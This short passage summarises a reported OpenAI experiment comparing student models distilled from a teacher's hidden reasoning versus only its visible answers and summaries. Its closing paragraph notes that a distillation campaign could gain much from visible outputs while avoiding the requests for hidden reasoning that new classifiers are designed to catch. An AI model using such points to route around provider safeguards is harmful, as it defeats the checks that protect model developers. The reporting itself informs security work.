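An OpenAI experiment suggests that hidden reasoning may be less valuable than the effort to protect it implies. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. The training data for one version included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the data for the other included only what ordinary users see, including summaries of the reasoning.

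The version with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when both versions could use the most computation OpenAI tested, and the other version did better with less. The experiment suggests that a campaign could gain a lot from visible answers alone, without sending the requests for hidden reasoning that Anthropic's and OpenAI's new classifiers are designed to catch. It doesn't show that distillation is unimportant, because both versions had learned from the teacher.
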